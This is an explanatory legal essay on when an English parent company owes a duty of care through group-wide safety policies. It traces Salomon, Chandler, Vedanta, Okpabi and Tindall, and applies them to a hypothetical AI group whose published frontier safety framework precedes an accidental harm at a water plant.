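# Parent company duty of care from group-wide safety policies, and what it means for frontier AI safety frameworks

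## Separate companies, negligence and AI safety frameworks

Most large businesses are groups of companies, in which a parent company controls its subsidiaries through the shares it holds in them. English law treats each company in the group as a separate legal person with its own property and debts, so someone injured by a subsidiary normally has a claim only against that subsidiary. Since 2012, however, English courts have accepted that a parent may also be liable for its own carelessness if it involved itself closely enough in whatever caused the injury. To claim against the parent in negligence, the injured person must show that it owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming a particular person or class of people.

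Much of the litigation has concerned group-wide policies, the rules and standards that a parent issues for all the companies it controls. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about a copper mine in Zambia, and *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), about oil leaks in the Niger Delta, the UK Supreme Court let claims against the parents go forward. Neither ruling settled whether the parent was liable, as the Institute of Directors told company boards in *Parent Company Liability for a Subsidiary's Operations* (2021). AI developers now publish their own safety policies, and some of these developers belong to larger groups. No English court has decided whether a parent that publishes such a policy takes on legal responsibility for what its AI subsidiary does.

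### Safety frameworks and a worked example

A frontier AI safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests its most capable models for, and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when the evaluation organisation METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, typically the point at which a model could help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, or could automate cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. Most say when they run tests, usually before release and often also during training and after release. Nearly all describe how they protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it, and all twelve describe safeguards on the released model. Nine give conditions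 for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it.

In a hypothetical English group, the parent company, Holdings, owns all the shares in Lab, which develops AI. Holdings publishes a framework that requires every model in the group to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Lab trains and releases a model. An agent built on the model (a program that uses it to carry out tasks with little human input) disrupts the chemical dosing at an English water plant, and residents who drink the water fall ill. Nobody intended the harm. These facts leave open whether anyone ran the tests, who did, how good the tests were, and what Holdings told the public about its own part in them. Later sections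 change one fact at a time.

### Why owning Lab does not make Holdings liable

The obvious company for the residents to sue is Lab. They may also want to sue Holdings, because Lab could have no money, or could have ceased to exist by the time anyone brings a claim. Holdings' ownership of Lab will not help their claim against it.

The rule comes from *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896. Aron Salomon had sold his business to a new company in which he came to hold 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and members of his family held the other six. He also took £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on the company's assets, so he ranked ahead of its ordinary creditors. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that Salomon should pay its debts because the company was only Salomon under another name. The trial judge agreed, on the ground that the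 company had acted as Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal also found against Salomon, but on the ground that the arrangement was contrary to the true intent of the Companies Act 1862.

Lord Halsbury rejected both arguments. If the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. If it did not exist, it could not be anyone's agent. The Act required seven shareholders with at least one share each, and he found nothing in it about their motives or their independence from one another. Once validly formed, a company was "like any other independent person", with its own rights and liabilities.

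The dominant shareholder in that case was an individual, but the same rule applies when the shareholder is another company. As a shareholder, Holdings can normally lose only what it has invested in Lab or agreed to invest.

### Piercing the veil, vicarious liability and the parent's own negligence

Discussion of parent companies often runs together three quite different legal ideas, only one of which matters here.

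In rare cases a court will disregard the separate company, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Supreme Court left little room for this in *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), a divorce case about properties held by a husband's companies. As the New Law Journal reported, Lord Sumption confined the power to cases where someone already under a legal obligation deliberately evades it, or frustrates its enforcement, by putting a company they control in the way. The court may then only take away the advantage gained by doing so. Mr Prest had not done this, and his wife won on other grounds. Holdings has not done it either, because nobody had fallen ill when it set up Lab, so it had no obligation to the residents to evade. A group that puts a risky business into a separate company in case something goes wrong later is using the company form in much the way that *Salomon* permits.

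Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a tort (a civil wrong) committed by another, usually an employee, without disregarding the company's separate legal personality. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court described it as an unusual form of liability and kept to a two-stage test. The relationship between the two must be employment or something close to it, and the wrong must be closely connected with the work the wrongdoer was authorised to do. Lab could therefore be vicariously liable for the carelessness of an engineer it employs, but Holdings could not be liable simply as a shareholder, because the engineer works for Lab.

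An AI system is not a legal person, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026). It therefore cannot commit a tort for which somebody else could be vicariously liable.

The remaining claim is that Holdings was itself negligent. In *Developments in parent company liability* (2019), the barrister Harry Sheehan calls corporate separateness a "red herring" in these cases, since the claimant relies on what the parent did and not on the shares it holds. Similarly, a company director who personally commits a tort cannot escape liability by pointing to the job title. Sheehan also cites *Watson v British Boxing Board of Control* (2000), in which an injured boxer successfully sued the body that licensed the sport. The Board was not a parent company, but it owed a duty because of its part in regulating the fight.

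Ownership still matters in practice because a parent has more scope than an outside adviser to intervene in its subsidiary's affairs, but the duty of care depends on the intervention itself.

### What the residents would have to prove

A claim in negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The residents must show that Holdings owed them a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable company in its position would have done. They must then show that the breach caused their illness, and that the illness is damage of a kind for which courts award compensation, as bodily illness plainly is. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, which some lawyers count as a separate element, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* does.

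A claim fails if any one element is missing. Suppose that Holdings owed the residents a duty and carelessly skipped one of the tests in its framework. If that test would have missed the fault anyway, and Lab would have released the same model on the same day, the residents can prove duty, breach and damage but will probably still lose on causation. They ordinarily have to show, on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not), that they would not have fallen ill "but for" the breach. If Holdings instead owed a duty and did everything a careful parent could do, there is no breach, however ill the residents are. The Institute of Directors likewise tells its members that a parent with a duty of care can still defend itself by showing that it met the required standard.

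Few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the English courts. The closest thing to guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body backed by the Ministry of Justice. The barristers who drafted it, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, were restating existing law, and their statement does not bind any judge. They saw no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI, but they distinguished between ways the harm might come about. According to the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have. Where an AI system does harm while acting autonomously, Whittaker reports, liability is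 likely unless the harm was unforeseeable. Because of this distinction, nobody in the worked example has bad intentions.

Even Lab may therefore not be liable, since a general-purpose model has many possible uses and Lab may not have been able to foresee this one. The statement describes a supply chain that runs from data providers and model developers to users and affected third parties. Lab at least has a recognised place in that chain, while a company that merely owns a developer has no separate place in it.

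### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The hardest element of a claim against Holdings is the duty of care. People must take care not to injure others, but they generally have no duty to protect others from dangers they did not create.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024) shows how harsh this can be. In March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice, got out of his car and began waving at traffic to slow down. The police came, put up a "slow" sign, swept the debris off the road and left, taking the sign with them. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing him. The court called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public but dismissed the negligence claim brought by Tindall's widow.

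Under their test, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant "had done nothing at all", not even beginning the activity that led to the claim. If the police had stayed away, the ice would still have been there. Mrs Tindall's best argument was that Kendall would also have been there, warning drivers. The court accepted that a defendant who deters another rescuer can owe a duty for that reason, but only if the defendant knew or ought to have known they were doing so. The officers had no reason to think Kendall was anything other than a casualty.

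Older cases fit the same test. A public authority that took 178 days to repair a sea wall it could have repaired in 14 was not liable to the flooded landowners, because their land would have flooded even if it had done nothing. A fire brigade that switched off a working sprinkler system was liable when the building burned down. These defendants were public bodies, but the same principles apply to private ones.

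The comparison also deals with an old puzzle about acts and omissions. A driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into another. The driver made matters worse and owed a duty, even though forgetting looks like a mere omission, because the activity as a whole was driving and the collision would not have happened if the driver had never driven there. Lab is in much the same position if it releases a model without adequate tests, because the model would not exist without Lab.

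Holdings is harder to classify. If it only published a framework, Lab would presumably have released the same model without that framework, and the residents would have drunk the same water. In that case, Holdings only failed to protect them. The answer may change if people at Holdings decided to release the model, or if Lab dropped its own tests because the framework had replaced them and Holdings ought to have realised this. *Tindall* was not about a corporate group, and much depends on what a judge takes Holdings' "activity" to have been.

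The rule that nobody need protect a stranger has exceptions. The UK Supreme Court started from a list of them by two academic lawyers, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. On their account, a duty to protect can arise when the defendant has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant, has prevented someone else from doing so, has a special level of control over the source of the danger, or has a status that carries the obligation. The control exception might help the residents, since Holdings owns every share in Lab, but its best-known example concerns prison officers with young offenders in their custody, and the justices in *Tindall* found no clear authority for extending it beyond parental or quasi-parental responsibility.

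Assumption of responsibility looks like the more natural fit for a published safety promise. Under this principle, someone who undertakes a task or a protective role for others may owe them a duty to perform it with care. Courts look closely at what the defendant undertook. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number to say that her former partner was coming back to kill her, and the call handler said that the call would go to the local force. The police arrived too late. The Supreme Court held by five to two that they had not assumed responsibility for her safety, because the handler had promised to pass on the call and had not said how quickly anyone would come. That caller had spoken to the handler, whereas the residents in the worked example may never have heard of Holdings. A framework published to the world at large is not obviously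 a promise to the people who drink from one water plant.

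## What the Supreme Court decided in Vedanta and Okpabi

At least one English parent company has lost a claim of this kind at trial, although nobody in the case relied on a published promise. In 1959 David Chandler began loading bricks at Uxbridge for Cape Building Products. Asbestos board was made in an open-sided factory on the same site, and dust drifted from it to where he worked. He worked at the site for about eighteen months in all. Some fifty years later he developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. By then his employer no longer existed and its old insurance policy excluded the disease, so he sued its parent, Cape plc.

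Chandler won, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012). The judges understood it to be one of the first cases in which an employee had proved at trial that their employer's parent company was liable.

The evidence was thin, mostly old board minutes and letters, and the only live witness was an 89-year-old doctor. But the trial judge found that Cape had employed a medical adviser responsible for the health of every employee in the group, and a chief chemist who looked for ways to suppress the dust. The subsidiary had taken over the asbestos business from Cape and kept Cape's working practices. Cape's board still discussed and authorised many aspects of production. Cape had itself made asbestos board in the open-sided factory until 1956, so it knew what the conditions were.

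On appeal, Cape argued that much of this was normal for a parent company. Parents share directors with their subsidiaries and approve their spending, and that should not make them responsible for safety. The appeal judges agreed that being a parent was not enough, but they held that a parent could owe a duty without having absolute control of the subsidiary. Lady Justice Arden identified four indicators, all present in Chandler's case, that the law may make a parent responsible for the health and safety of a subsidiary's employees:

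1. The two companies' businesses are the same in a relevant respect.
2. The parent has, or ought to have, superior knowledge of some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry.
3. The parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe.
4. The parent knows, or ought to foresee, that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on it to use that superior knowledge for their protection.

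Cape therefore had a duty either to advise its subsidiary on what to do about the dust or to make sure the subsidiary did it.

The residents in the worked example would have difficulty meeting the four indicators. They do not work for Lab, and if all the group's AI expertise is in Lab, Holdings has no superior knowledge for anyone to rely on. If the indicators were the only way to establish a duty, most people living near a subsidiary's operations would have no claim against the parent.

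### Vedanta and the Zambian copper mine

The UK Supreme Court's *Lungowe and others v Vedanta Resources plc and another* (2019), usually known as *Vedanta*, concerned claims by 1,826 Zambian citizens who were neighbours of a copper mine, not employees. They said that discharges from the mine had made them ill, damaged their property and cost them income. Konkola Copper Mines, a Zambian subsidiary of the UK company Vedanta, owned and operated the mine.

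The villagers sued both companies in England in July 2015. An EU regulation then in force entitled them to sue Vedanta, a UK-based company, in its home courts, but they needed the court's permission to sue Konkola, a foreign company. The rule they used applies where the foreign company is a "necessary or proper party" to a claim against another party, known as the anchor defendant. There must also be a real issue to be tried between the claimants and the anchor defendant.

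This is why the judges had to consider Vedanta's duty of care years before any trial. If Vedanta plainly owed the villagers no duty, there was no real issue between them, and the villagers could not use their claim against Vedanta to sue Konkola in England. The companies could therefore try to defeat the English case against Konkola without producing evidence about whether the mine had caused pollution.

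A real issue is one on which the claimant has a real rather than fanciful prospect of success. Courts use the same test when a defendant asks for summary judgment, which is a decision on a claim without a trial. The judge starts with the facts the claimants allege and asks whether they would have a realistic claim if those facts were true. If the defendant produces evidence to the contrary, it will often show only that there is a dispute to be resolved at trial.

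The judge must also consider evidence that might emerge later, particularly at disclosure, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment in *Vedanta*, called the extent of the parent's intervention a pure question of fact. He thought it "blindingly obvious" that the answer would depend heavily on company documents the villagers had not yet seen.

Vedanta's barristers had some good arguments. The villagers did not allege that any of the group's standards were inadequate. They complained about what Vedanta had failed to do, whereas in *Chandler* the parent itself had put the dangerous system in place. The barristers said that a duty to everyone living near every subsidiary would be owed to an almost unlimited class of people, and that a holding company could meet it only by sending its own specialists to run operations on site. They also objected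 that the lower courts had relied on earlier rulings that had found a duty merely arguable. Later claimants would have to rely on *Vedanta* in the same way, because it too found only that a duty was arguable.

The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the companies' appeals. Vedanta had offered to be sued in Zambia, and the justices agreed that England was not the natural place for the case. But they allowed it to proceed in England because there was a real risk that the villagers could not get justice in Zambia. The villagers were extremely poor, neither legal aid nor no-win-no-fee agreements were available there for such a claim, and no local legal team had suitable experience of litigation on this scale.

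### Lord Briggs's test for a parent's duty

At paragraph 49, Lord Briggs said that whether a parent company owes a duty of care depends on how far, and in what way, it used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise the management" of its subsidiary's relevant operations. He did not think parent companies needed a special test.

Any parent has the opportunity because it owns the shares, so what counts is how it uses it. The word "relevant" means that it also matters which activity the parent is involved in. If Holdings sets Lab's pay scales and chooses its offices, it is closely involved in Lab's business but not in the activity that made the residents ill. Helping Lab decide how to test a model would be involvement in that activity. The list also includes advice, so a parent cannot escape a duty of care simply by showing that the subsidiary had the final say.

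Lord Briggs declined to force every case into a set of categories, including the four indicators from *Chandler*, because he thought corporate groups vary too much. Some parents are passive investors in separate businesses, while others run the whole group as a single enterprise with almost no regard for which company employs whom. The sustainability consultancy BSR, in *How Companies Should Respond to the Vedanta Ruling*, described the result as freeing claimants from a "straitjacket".

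Paragraph 52 of *Vedanta* has the most obvious bearing on AI frameworks. Vedanta had argued that a parent never incurs a duty of care merely by setting group-wide policies and expecting each subsidiary's managers to comply. The argument drew on the Court of Appeal's 2018 decision in *Okpabi*, which the Supreme Court had not yet considered. Lord Briggs did not accept this as a reliable limit on a parent's duty, because a group guideline might contain a systemic error that could injure people outside the company if a subsidiary followed the guideline as a matter of course.

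He added that even if a policy does not create a duty by itself, a parent may acquire one by taking active steps, through training, supervision and enforcement, to see that its subsidiaries carry out the policy. Plaut (2019), in *Supreme Court rules Zambian villagers' case against Vedanta must be heard*, reproduced this passage alongside the claimants' account of the case. A parent may also be responsible if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries but does not.

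Lord Briggs rejected the proposition that group policies can never create a duty, but he did not say that they always or even usually do. Holdings can therefore no longer have the residents' claim thrown out early solely because its framework was only a policy.

The villagers had few internal documents, so they relied on Vedanta's published materials to show that it had intervened enough. In those materials, Vedanta described itself as having set environmental standards for its subsidiaries and implemented them through training, monitoring and enforcement. Lord Briggs held that the materials were enough on their own to make it "well arguable" that a trial would show that Vedanta had intervened sufficiently at the mine (paragraph 61, quoted in Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care*, 2019).

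The commentary predicted that published materials would be important in later claims. Section 414C of the Companies Act requires a quoted company's strategic report to include information about environmental, social, community and human rights matters, so large companies cannot stay silent about them. But such a report is only evidence of what the parent did. Vedanta could still prove at trial that it had done less than it said in its publications.

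### Okpabi and the Niger Delta oil spills

The UK Supreme Court still had to hear *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell plc and another* (2021) after deciding *Vedanta*, although Lord Hamblen remarked at the start of the judgment that everyone might have expected *Vedanta* to settle the case without a hearing. The court spent much of the judgment explaining how courts should handle *Vedanta*.

The claimants came from two communities in Rivers State, Nigeria. The king and chiefs of Ogale, a farming and fishing community of about 40,000 people, sued on its behalf, while 2,335 people from Bille, a remote community among the creeks, sued as individuals. They said that repeated spills from pipelines and related equipment had contaminated their land and water, and that nobody had cleaned up properly. Shell's Nigerian subsidiary operated the pipelines for a joint venture in which it held 30% and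 the Nigerian state oil company held 55%.

The claimants alleged that Royal Dutch Shell, the UK-based parent, exercised significant control over the subsidiary's operations or had assumed responsibility for them. They relied partly on the parent's mandatory health, safety and environmental policies. As in *Vedanta*, the claim against the parent was the anchor for the claim against the subsidiary, so the parties had to argue about the duty of care first.

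The High Court judge found no arguable duty in January 2017. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one a year later, with Lord Justice Sales dissenting. Four Supreme Court justices unanimously reversed that decision in February 2021, mainly because of how the lower courts had approached the case.

The claimants filed 26 witness statements and expert reports and Shell filed 17, and the statements ran to over 2,000 pages. The High Court judge weighed this evidence and made findings as if at trial. The Court of Appeal identified mistakes in his approach but then treated the evidence in much the same way. For example, one of the two judges in its majority accepted that the parent did not have the means to supervise the subsidiary's operations, although the claimants' witnesses disputed this, no one had cross-examined Shell's witnesses, and there had been almost no disclosure.

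Lord Hamblen called this a mini-trial. He said the judges should have concentrated on the claimants' formal statement of their case and accepted the facts alleged in it unless they were demonstrably untrue or unsupportable. He also criticised the claimants for never amending that statement, even though their evidence went far beyond it.

One of the appeal judges had disregarded the possibility that disclosure might help the claimants, reasoning that jurisdiction depended on the material already available. Lord Hamblen said that the court should have asked whether there were reasonable grounds for believing that disclosure might materially alter the evidence. This mattered in *Okpabi* because two internal Shell documents about how the group controlled its companies emerged only during the first appeal. Without an appeal, the claim would have ended before any judge had seen them.

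### The four routes

After *Vedanta*, the *Okpabi* claimants reorganised their argument under four headings, which they called "Vedanta routes", although Lord Briggs had not set out a numbered list. The table pairs each route with a version of the worked example.

| Route | What the parent does | In the worked example | The ruling in *Okpabi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing the activity | Takes over the relevant activity, or manages it jointly with the subsidiary | Holdings' staff decide with Lab's whether a model is ready for release | Real issue to be tried |
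| 2. Issuing a faulty policy | Gives defective advice or issues a defective group-wide policy, which the subsidiary follows as a matter of course | Holdings' framework prescribes a test that misses the fault, and Lab runs it as written | No ruling |
| 3. Enforcing a policy | Issues a group-wide policy and takes active steps to see that the subsidiary implements it | Holdings trains Lab's testers, audits their results and follows up problems | Real issue to be tried |
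| 4. Claiming publicly to supervise | Holds itself out as exercising a particular degree of supervision and control, whether or not it does | Holdings says publicly that it checks every model, and may never have checked one | No ruling |

Lord Hamblen accepted the routes as "convenient headings" but not as separate legal tests. A claimant does not win just by fitting a case under one of them, and the same facts can fall under two. If Holdings' employees sit on the committee that approves Lab's releases and use it to enforce the framework, the residents could plead both the first and third routes.

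The court found a real issue on routes 1 and 3, which meant that the claimants might succeed on them at trial. The justices preferred not to rule on routes 2 and 4 because the claimants had not built their formal case around either. Lord Hamblen also pointed out that the claimants had not yet identified any systemic error in Shell's policies. The court did not reject routes 2 and 4, but the support for route 4, and for route 2 at least when the claimants do not work for the group, still comes mainly from what Lord Briggs said in *Vedanta*. The publisher of an AI safety framework would probably worry about these two routes first.

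### Four errors in the Court of Appeal's approach

The mini-trial error was enough to decide the appeal, but Lord Hamblen also found four further errors in the majority's approach to the law of parent companies (paragraphs 143 to 151). His result did not depend on these comments, so strictly they do not bind later courts. However, all the other justices agreed with his judgment and the points come largely from *Vedanta*, so a High Court judge is very unlikely to ignore them.

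He began with group policies. One judge in the Court of Appeal majority had written that issuing mandatory policies "plainly cannot mean" that a parent has taken control of its subsidiaries in a way that creates a duty. The other wanted evidence that the parent had taken on enforcing its standards. To the extent they meant that a policy can never create a duty by itself, *Vedanta* had already rejected that view.

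The majority had also given too much weight to control. Lord Hamblen observed that every parent in a sense controls its subsidiaries, so control is only a starting point. The court should ask how far the parent took over or shared the management of the relevant activity. A subsidiary can keep the legal power to decide while people from the parent do the actual managing. In the worked example, Lab's board might formally approve every release but never have refused a recommendation to do so. The residents would want to know whether people from the parent wrote those recommendations, because that would suggest the parent was at least sharing in the management of releases.

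A third mistake was to start from a presumption against liability. The Chancellor of the High Court, one of the two judges in the majority, thought it would be surprising for a parent to set up a network of subsidiaries with their own managers if it meant to take responsibility for their operations itself. That has some force as common sense, but Lord Hamblen objected that it answered a factual question with a generalisation. Groups differ in how far they keep their companies apart, so the court has to examine how the particular group operates. Lord Justice Sales, dissenting, had similarly asked why the parent of a very large group should escape, because of its size, a duty that the parent of one subsidiary would owe on the same facts. Lord Hamblen generally preferred his analysis to the majority's.

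The last error was applying the threefold test for a duty of care that lawyers had drawn from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), a House of Lords case. The test required that the harm be foreseeable, that the relationship between the parties be sufficiently close (which lawyers call proximity), and that imposing a duty be fair, just and reasonable. The Court of Appeal majority held that the Nigerian claimants failed on the second and third parts. After *Vedanta*, this was the wrong framework. Judges should apply the established principles of negligence to the facts, because a claim against a parent company is not a new category of negligence that they must justify from scratch.

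This helps claimants, because it gives the defendant less room to argue that liability would be unfair to international businesses in general. It also leaves *Chandler* in a slightly odd position, since both courts in that case used *Caparo* to find Cape liable, though the Supreme Court showed no sign of doubting the result.

Holdings might argue that *Caparo* applies after all because harm from an autonomous AI agent is itself novel. Neither judgment rules that out. Lord Briggs and Lord Hamblen held only that a claim is not novel merely because the defendant is the parent of the company that did the damage.

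### Whether the rulings state a principle

A lawyer advising Holdings could read both judgments and still not know how much supervision creates a duty. Lord Briggs's list runs from advising to taking over, but he did not say where along that range a duty begins. He gave examples, which the claimants' barristers in *Okpabi* turned into four routes, and Lord Hamblen then warned against treating those routes as tests. A fair criticism is that this gives a company plenty of examples but no principle to apply to a case that resembles none of them.

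The judges decided that ordinary negligence law already covers the question, so a parent company is treated like any other defendant who may have become responsible for what someone else does. Courts have long had to decide when one person owes a duty to another because of harm done by a third, and Lord Briggs described the general principles as "not novel at all". He traced them to *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from the officers supervising them and damaged yachts.

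That answer works better for some routes than for others. When a parent manages a pipeline, running it is the parent's own activity, and courts readily accept a duty to avoid injuring people through one's own actions. A faulty policy can be treated similarly if the subsidiary would have operated more safely without it. On routes 3 and 4, however, the complaint will often be that the parent failed to prevent harm, and the claimants will then need an exception to the rule that nobody has to protect a stranger.

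The obvious grounds for a duty of care are control over the source of the danger and assumption of responsibility. Since *Tindall*, control looks like the weaker ground for a claim against a company. If Holdings only audits Lab's tests, or only says that it does, the residents will probably have to show that it assumed responsibility for protecting them. The criticism is right to the extent that ordinary negligence law is not yet clear on when a corporate parent assumes that responsibility.

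### What happened to the claims afterwards

No court will now decide whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty of care, because the parties settled. On 18 January 2021, less than a month before the judgment in *Okpabi*, they announced a settlement of all the claims brought by the villagers' solicitors, Leigh Day. Vedanta and Konkola did not admit liability, and the amount remains undisclosed, according to ESCR-Net's *Vedanta Resources PLC and Another v. Lungowe and Others*. The settlement covered over 2,500 villagers, including 643 children, which is more people than the original case covered, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*.

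The Shell claims, which began in late 2015, are still going. The parent, now called Shell plc, has sold the Nigerian subsidiary, which remains a defendant under the name Renaissance Africa Energy Company.

Since 2021, much of the argument has been about how the communities must prove which spills caused the damage. The Court of Appeal's *Alame and others -v- Shell* (2024) held that it would be wrong to manage the case as though the claims had to succeed or fail as a whole. The High Court then held a four-week trial of preliminary issues, mainly about Nigerian law, and Mrs Justice May gave her ruling on 20 June 2025 in *Alame and others -v- Shell and others* (2025). She found that a failure to clean up a spill could be a continuing breach, according to Leigh Day's *High Court confirms Shell Niger Delta oil pollution case can proceed* (2025). The solicitors said that Shell "can be held legally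 responsible" for old pollution, but the full trial had still to decide whether it was responsible.

In 2026 the Bille claimants won another procedural argument, as Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* (2026) reported. They had identified 106 spills between 2011 and 2013, and they also wanted to claim for damage from unrecorded spills. Mrs Justice Lambert allowed them to argue that the same systemic failures, including poor leak detection, had caused both. Shell says that "endemic oil theft" by criminals caused most of the destruction, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*.

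The same ruling reopened the dispute that went to the Supreme Court. Shell had contested jurisdiction partly with evidence that its Nigerian subsidiary was wholly autonomous. The Bille claimants now allege that Shell knowingly relied on false or misleading evidence from its witnesses, and they seek additional damages, according to allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026). No court has decided whether the allegation is true. Solicitors Journal reported that Shell wanted to postpone the issue until after a finding of liability, but that the judge will allow it into the liability trial, partly because it overlaps with the credibility of Shell's witnesses.

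That trial is due to begin in May 2027. The judge will have the internal documents and cross-examination that were missing in 2021, and so can decide whether the parent managed the pipelines or enforced its policies. Any finding about Shell's duty of care will probably be made formally under Nigerian law, which the parties agreed to treat as materially the same as English law for the 2021 appeal.

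## When a parent manages the activity or enforces its policy

The judge who tries the Shell claims in 2027 will have to decide whether the parent ran the pipelines or helped to run them (route 1), or took active steps to make sure the subsidiary followed the group's safety rules (route 3). Training staff in the rules, inspecting sites and following up on unfinished repairs would all be active steps, but merely circulating the rules would not.

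Both routes depend on the Supreme Court's distinction in *Okpabi* between control of a company and "de facto management of part of its activities" (paragraph 147). Management means particular people making decisions about a particular activity. If Holdings dismisses Lab's chief executive over poor sales, it has used its control of Lab without managing any testing. But if a Holdings engineer tells Lab's testers which failures they can ignore, Holdings is to that extent managing the testing, and would be even if it owned only half of Lab.

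Most of what parents do falls between those examples. They approve budgets, set targets and ask for reports, and a barrister can present the same monthly report as evidence of management or of an investor's ordinary prudence. The documents that the Shell claimants obtained show in detail how one large group arranged its budget approvals, targets and reporting.

### Shell's control documents

The claimants relied on two internal Shell documents. One was the group's general Control Framework, which a former employee of the Nigerian subsidiary handed over. The other covered health, security, safety and the environment, and Shell disclosed it under a court order. Shell disputes the claimants' reading of both, and no court has yet made findings about how the arrangements worked in practice.

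Shell had four layers of rules. Group Standards applied to every Shell company. Operating Standards dealt with the risks of a particular line of business, Manuals gave detailed instructions for carrying out the standards, and Technical Practices covered engineering and the running of wells and other assets. More than 170 of the group's engineering practices contained mandatory safety requirements, and the claimants said these practices covered the main parts of running a pipeline.

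The evidence about who reported to whom was more awkward for Shell than its policies, however detailed those were. The group divided its work among "Businesses" and "Functions", which were not companies. Oil production belonged to the Upstream business, whose head sat on the parent's executive committee and reported to the parent's chief executive. The Nigerian subsidiary had its own board and managing director, but it also came under Upstream, so its staff had two lines of authority above them.

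Under Shell's rule, the subsidiary took all the formal, binding decisions, because each company had to stay in control of its own assets and staff for legal and tax purposes. But the business line gave its advice and consent, and its approval "as a general rule, precedes corporate approval".

Suppose the subsidiary wanted to replace a stretch of corroded pipe. On the claimants' reading, someone in Upstream, using authority delegated by the parent's board, would agree to the plan before the subsidiary adopted it. A court that looked only at the subsidiary's board minutes would conclude that the subsidiary had made the decision. Shell replied that the parent could delegate only its own governance and its work on group strategy. Lord Hamblen pointed out that, under the Control Framework, the parent's chief executive and executive committee were responsible for the safe condition of the group's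 facilities.

The evidence on route 3 concerned what the parent did after issuing its rules. Each year the head of every business wrote to the parent's chief executive, executive committee and board to confirm how far its operations complied. The group had internal auditors, and the claimants said it made particular managers responsible for ensuring that the auditors' recommendations were carried out. If more than 1,000 litres of oil (about six barrels) spilled in a sensitive area, a member of the executive committee had to be told within 24 hours. The subsidiary sent the parent monthly figures on safety, the environment and equipment maintenance. According to the claimants, executive pay at the parent depended significantly on the subsidiary's sustainable development record, which had lowered the whole group's results.

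These facts do not all carry the same weight. Pay gives executives a reason to interfere in a subsidiary and a 24-hour report gives them the chance, but the claimants still have to show that the executives did interfere. An executive who reads about a spill and does nothing has not managed the subsidiary's activity.

The claimants tried to fill that gap with witness evidence. Rebecca Sedgwick, who had worked in the subsidiary's security department, said the subsidiary's managing director had "effectively a puppet role" and that senior people outside the subsidiary made the key safety decisions. Gene Sticco, a former manager at head office, said one regional manager could go straight to the head of the subsidiary and tell him what the executive committee wanted.

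Shell argued that the subsidiary made all the relevant operational decisions, knew more than the parent about producing oil in Nigeria, and was responsible for applying the group's standards. In 2018 the majority of the Court of Appeal largely agreed. Lord Justice Simon thought the claimants' argument "proved too much", because it showed that Shell standardised its practices in every country where it worked. The Chancellor added that a parent could approve its subsidiary's spending without controlling the subsidiary's operations.

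That objection is sound, even though the majority's decision was overturned. A parent that sends identical rules to a hundred subsidiaries may be running none of them, but it could still be running one. Lord Justice Sales, dissenting, explained how the rules could help it do so. Head office could review how the Nigerian managers were applying a mandatory standard and, if it was unhappy, use the standard as the basis for requiring a specific measure. Showing whether it ever did so would require evidence about day-to-day operations, and in 2021 the claimants had almost no operational documents.

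In a separate case brought by Nigerian farmers and the campaign group Milieudefensie, the Court of Appeal in The Hague held in January 2021 that Shell's parent company owed a duty of care over the lack of a leak detection system on a pipeline at Oruma. The court applied Nigerian law, guided by *Vedanta*, and found the duty because the parent had involved itself in whether the subsidiary should fit such systems. The duty did not extend to everything else the subsidiary did with its pipelines.

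### Two claims that failed

In *Thompson v The Renwick Group plc* (2014), a man who had handled raw asbestos in the 1970s sued Renwick, the holding company of the haulage business that had employed him. He won at first, largely because Renwick had appointed a director of the subsidiary who was responsible for health and safety there. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. A director who runs a subsidiary's business ordinarily acts for the subsidiary, whoever appointed him. The companies in the group had shared some resources and a trading name, but there was no evidence that Renwick itself did anything except hold shares, that it had ever run a haulage business, or that it knew more about asbestos than its subsidiary did.

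The main difference from *Chandler* is that Mr Thompson could not point to anybody doing Renwick's own work at the place where he breathed in the dust. In *Chandler*, the parent company, Cape, employed a medical adviser and a chief chemist and gave them jobs that covered the whole group.

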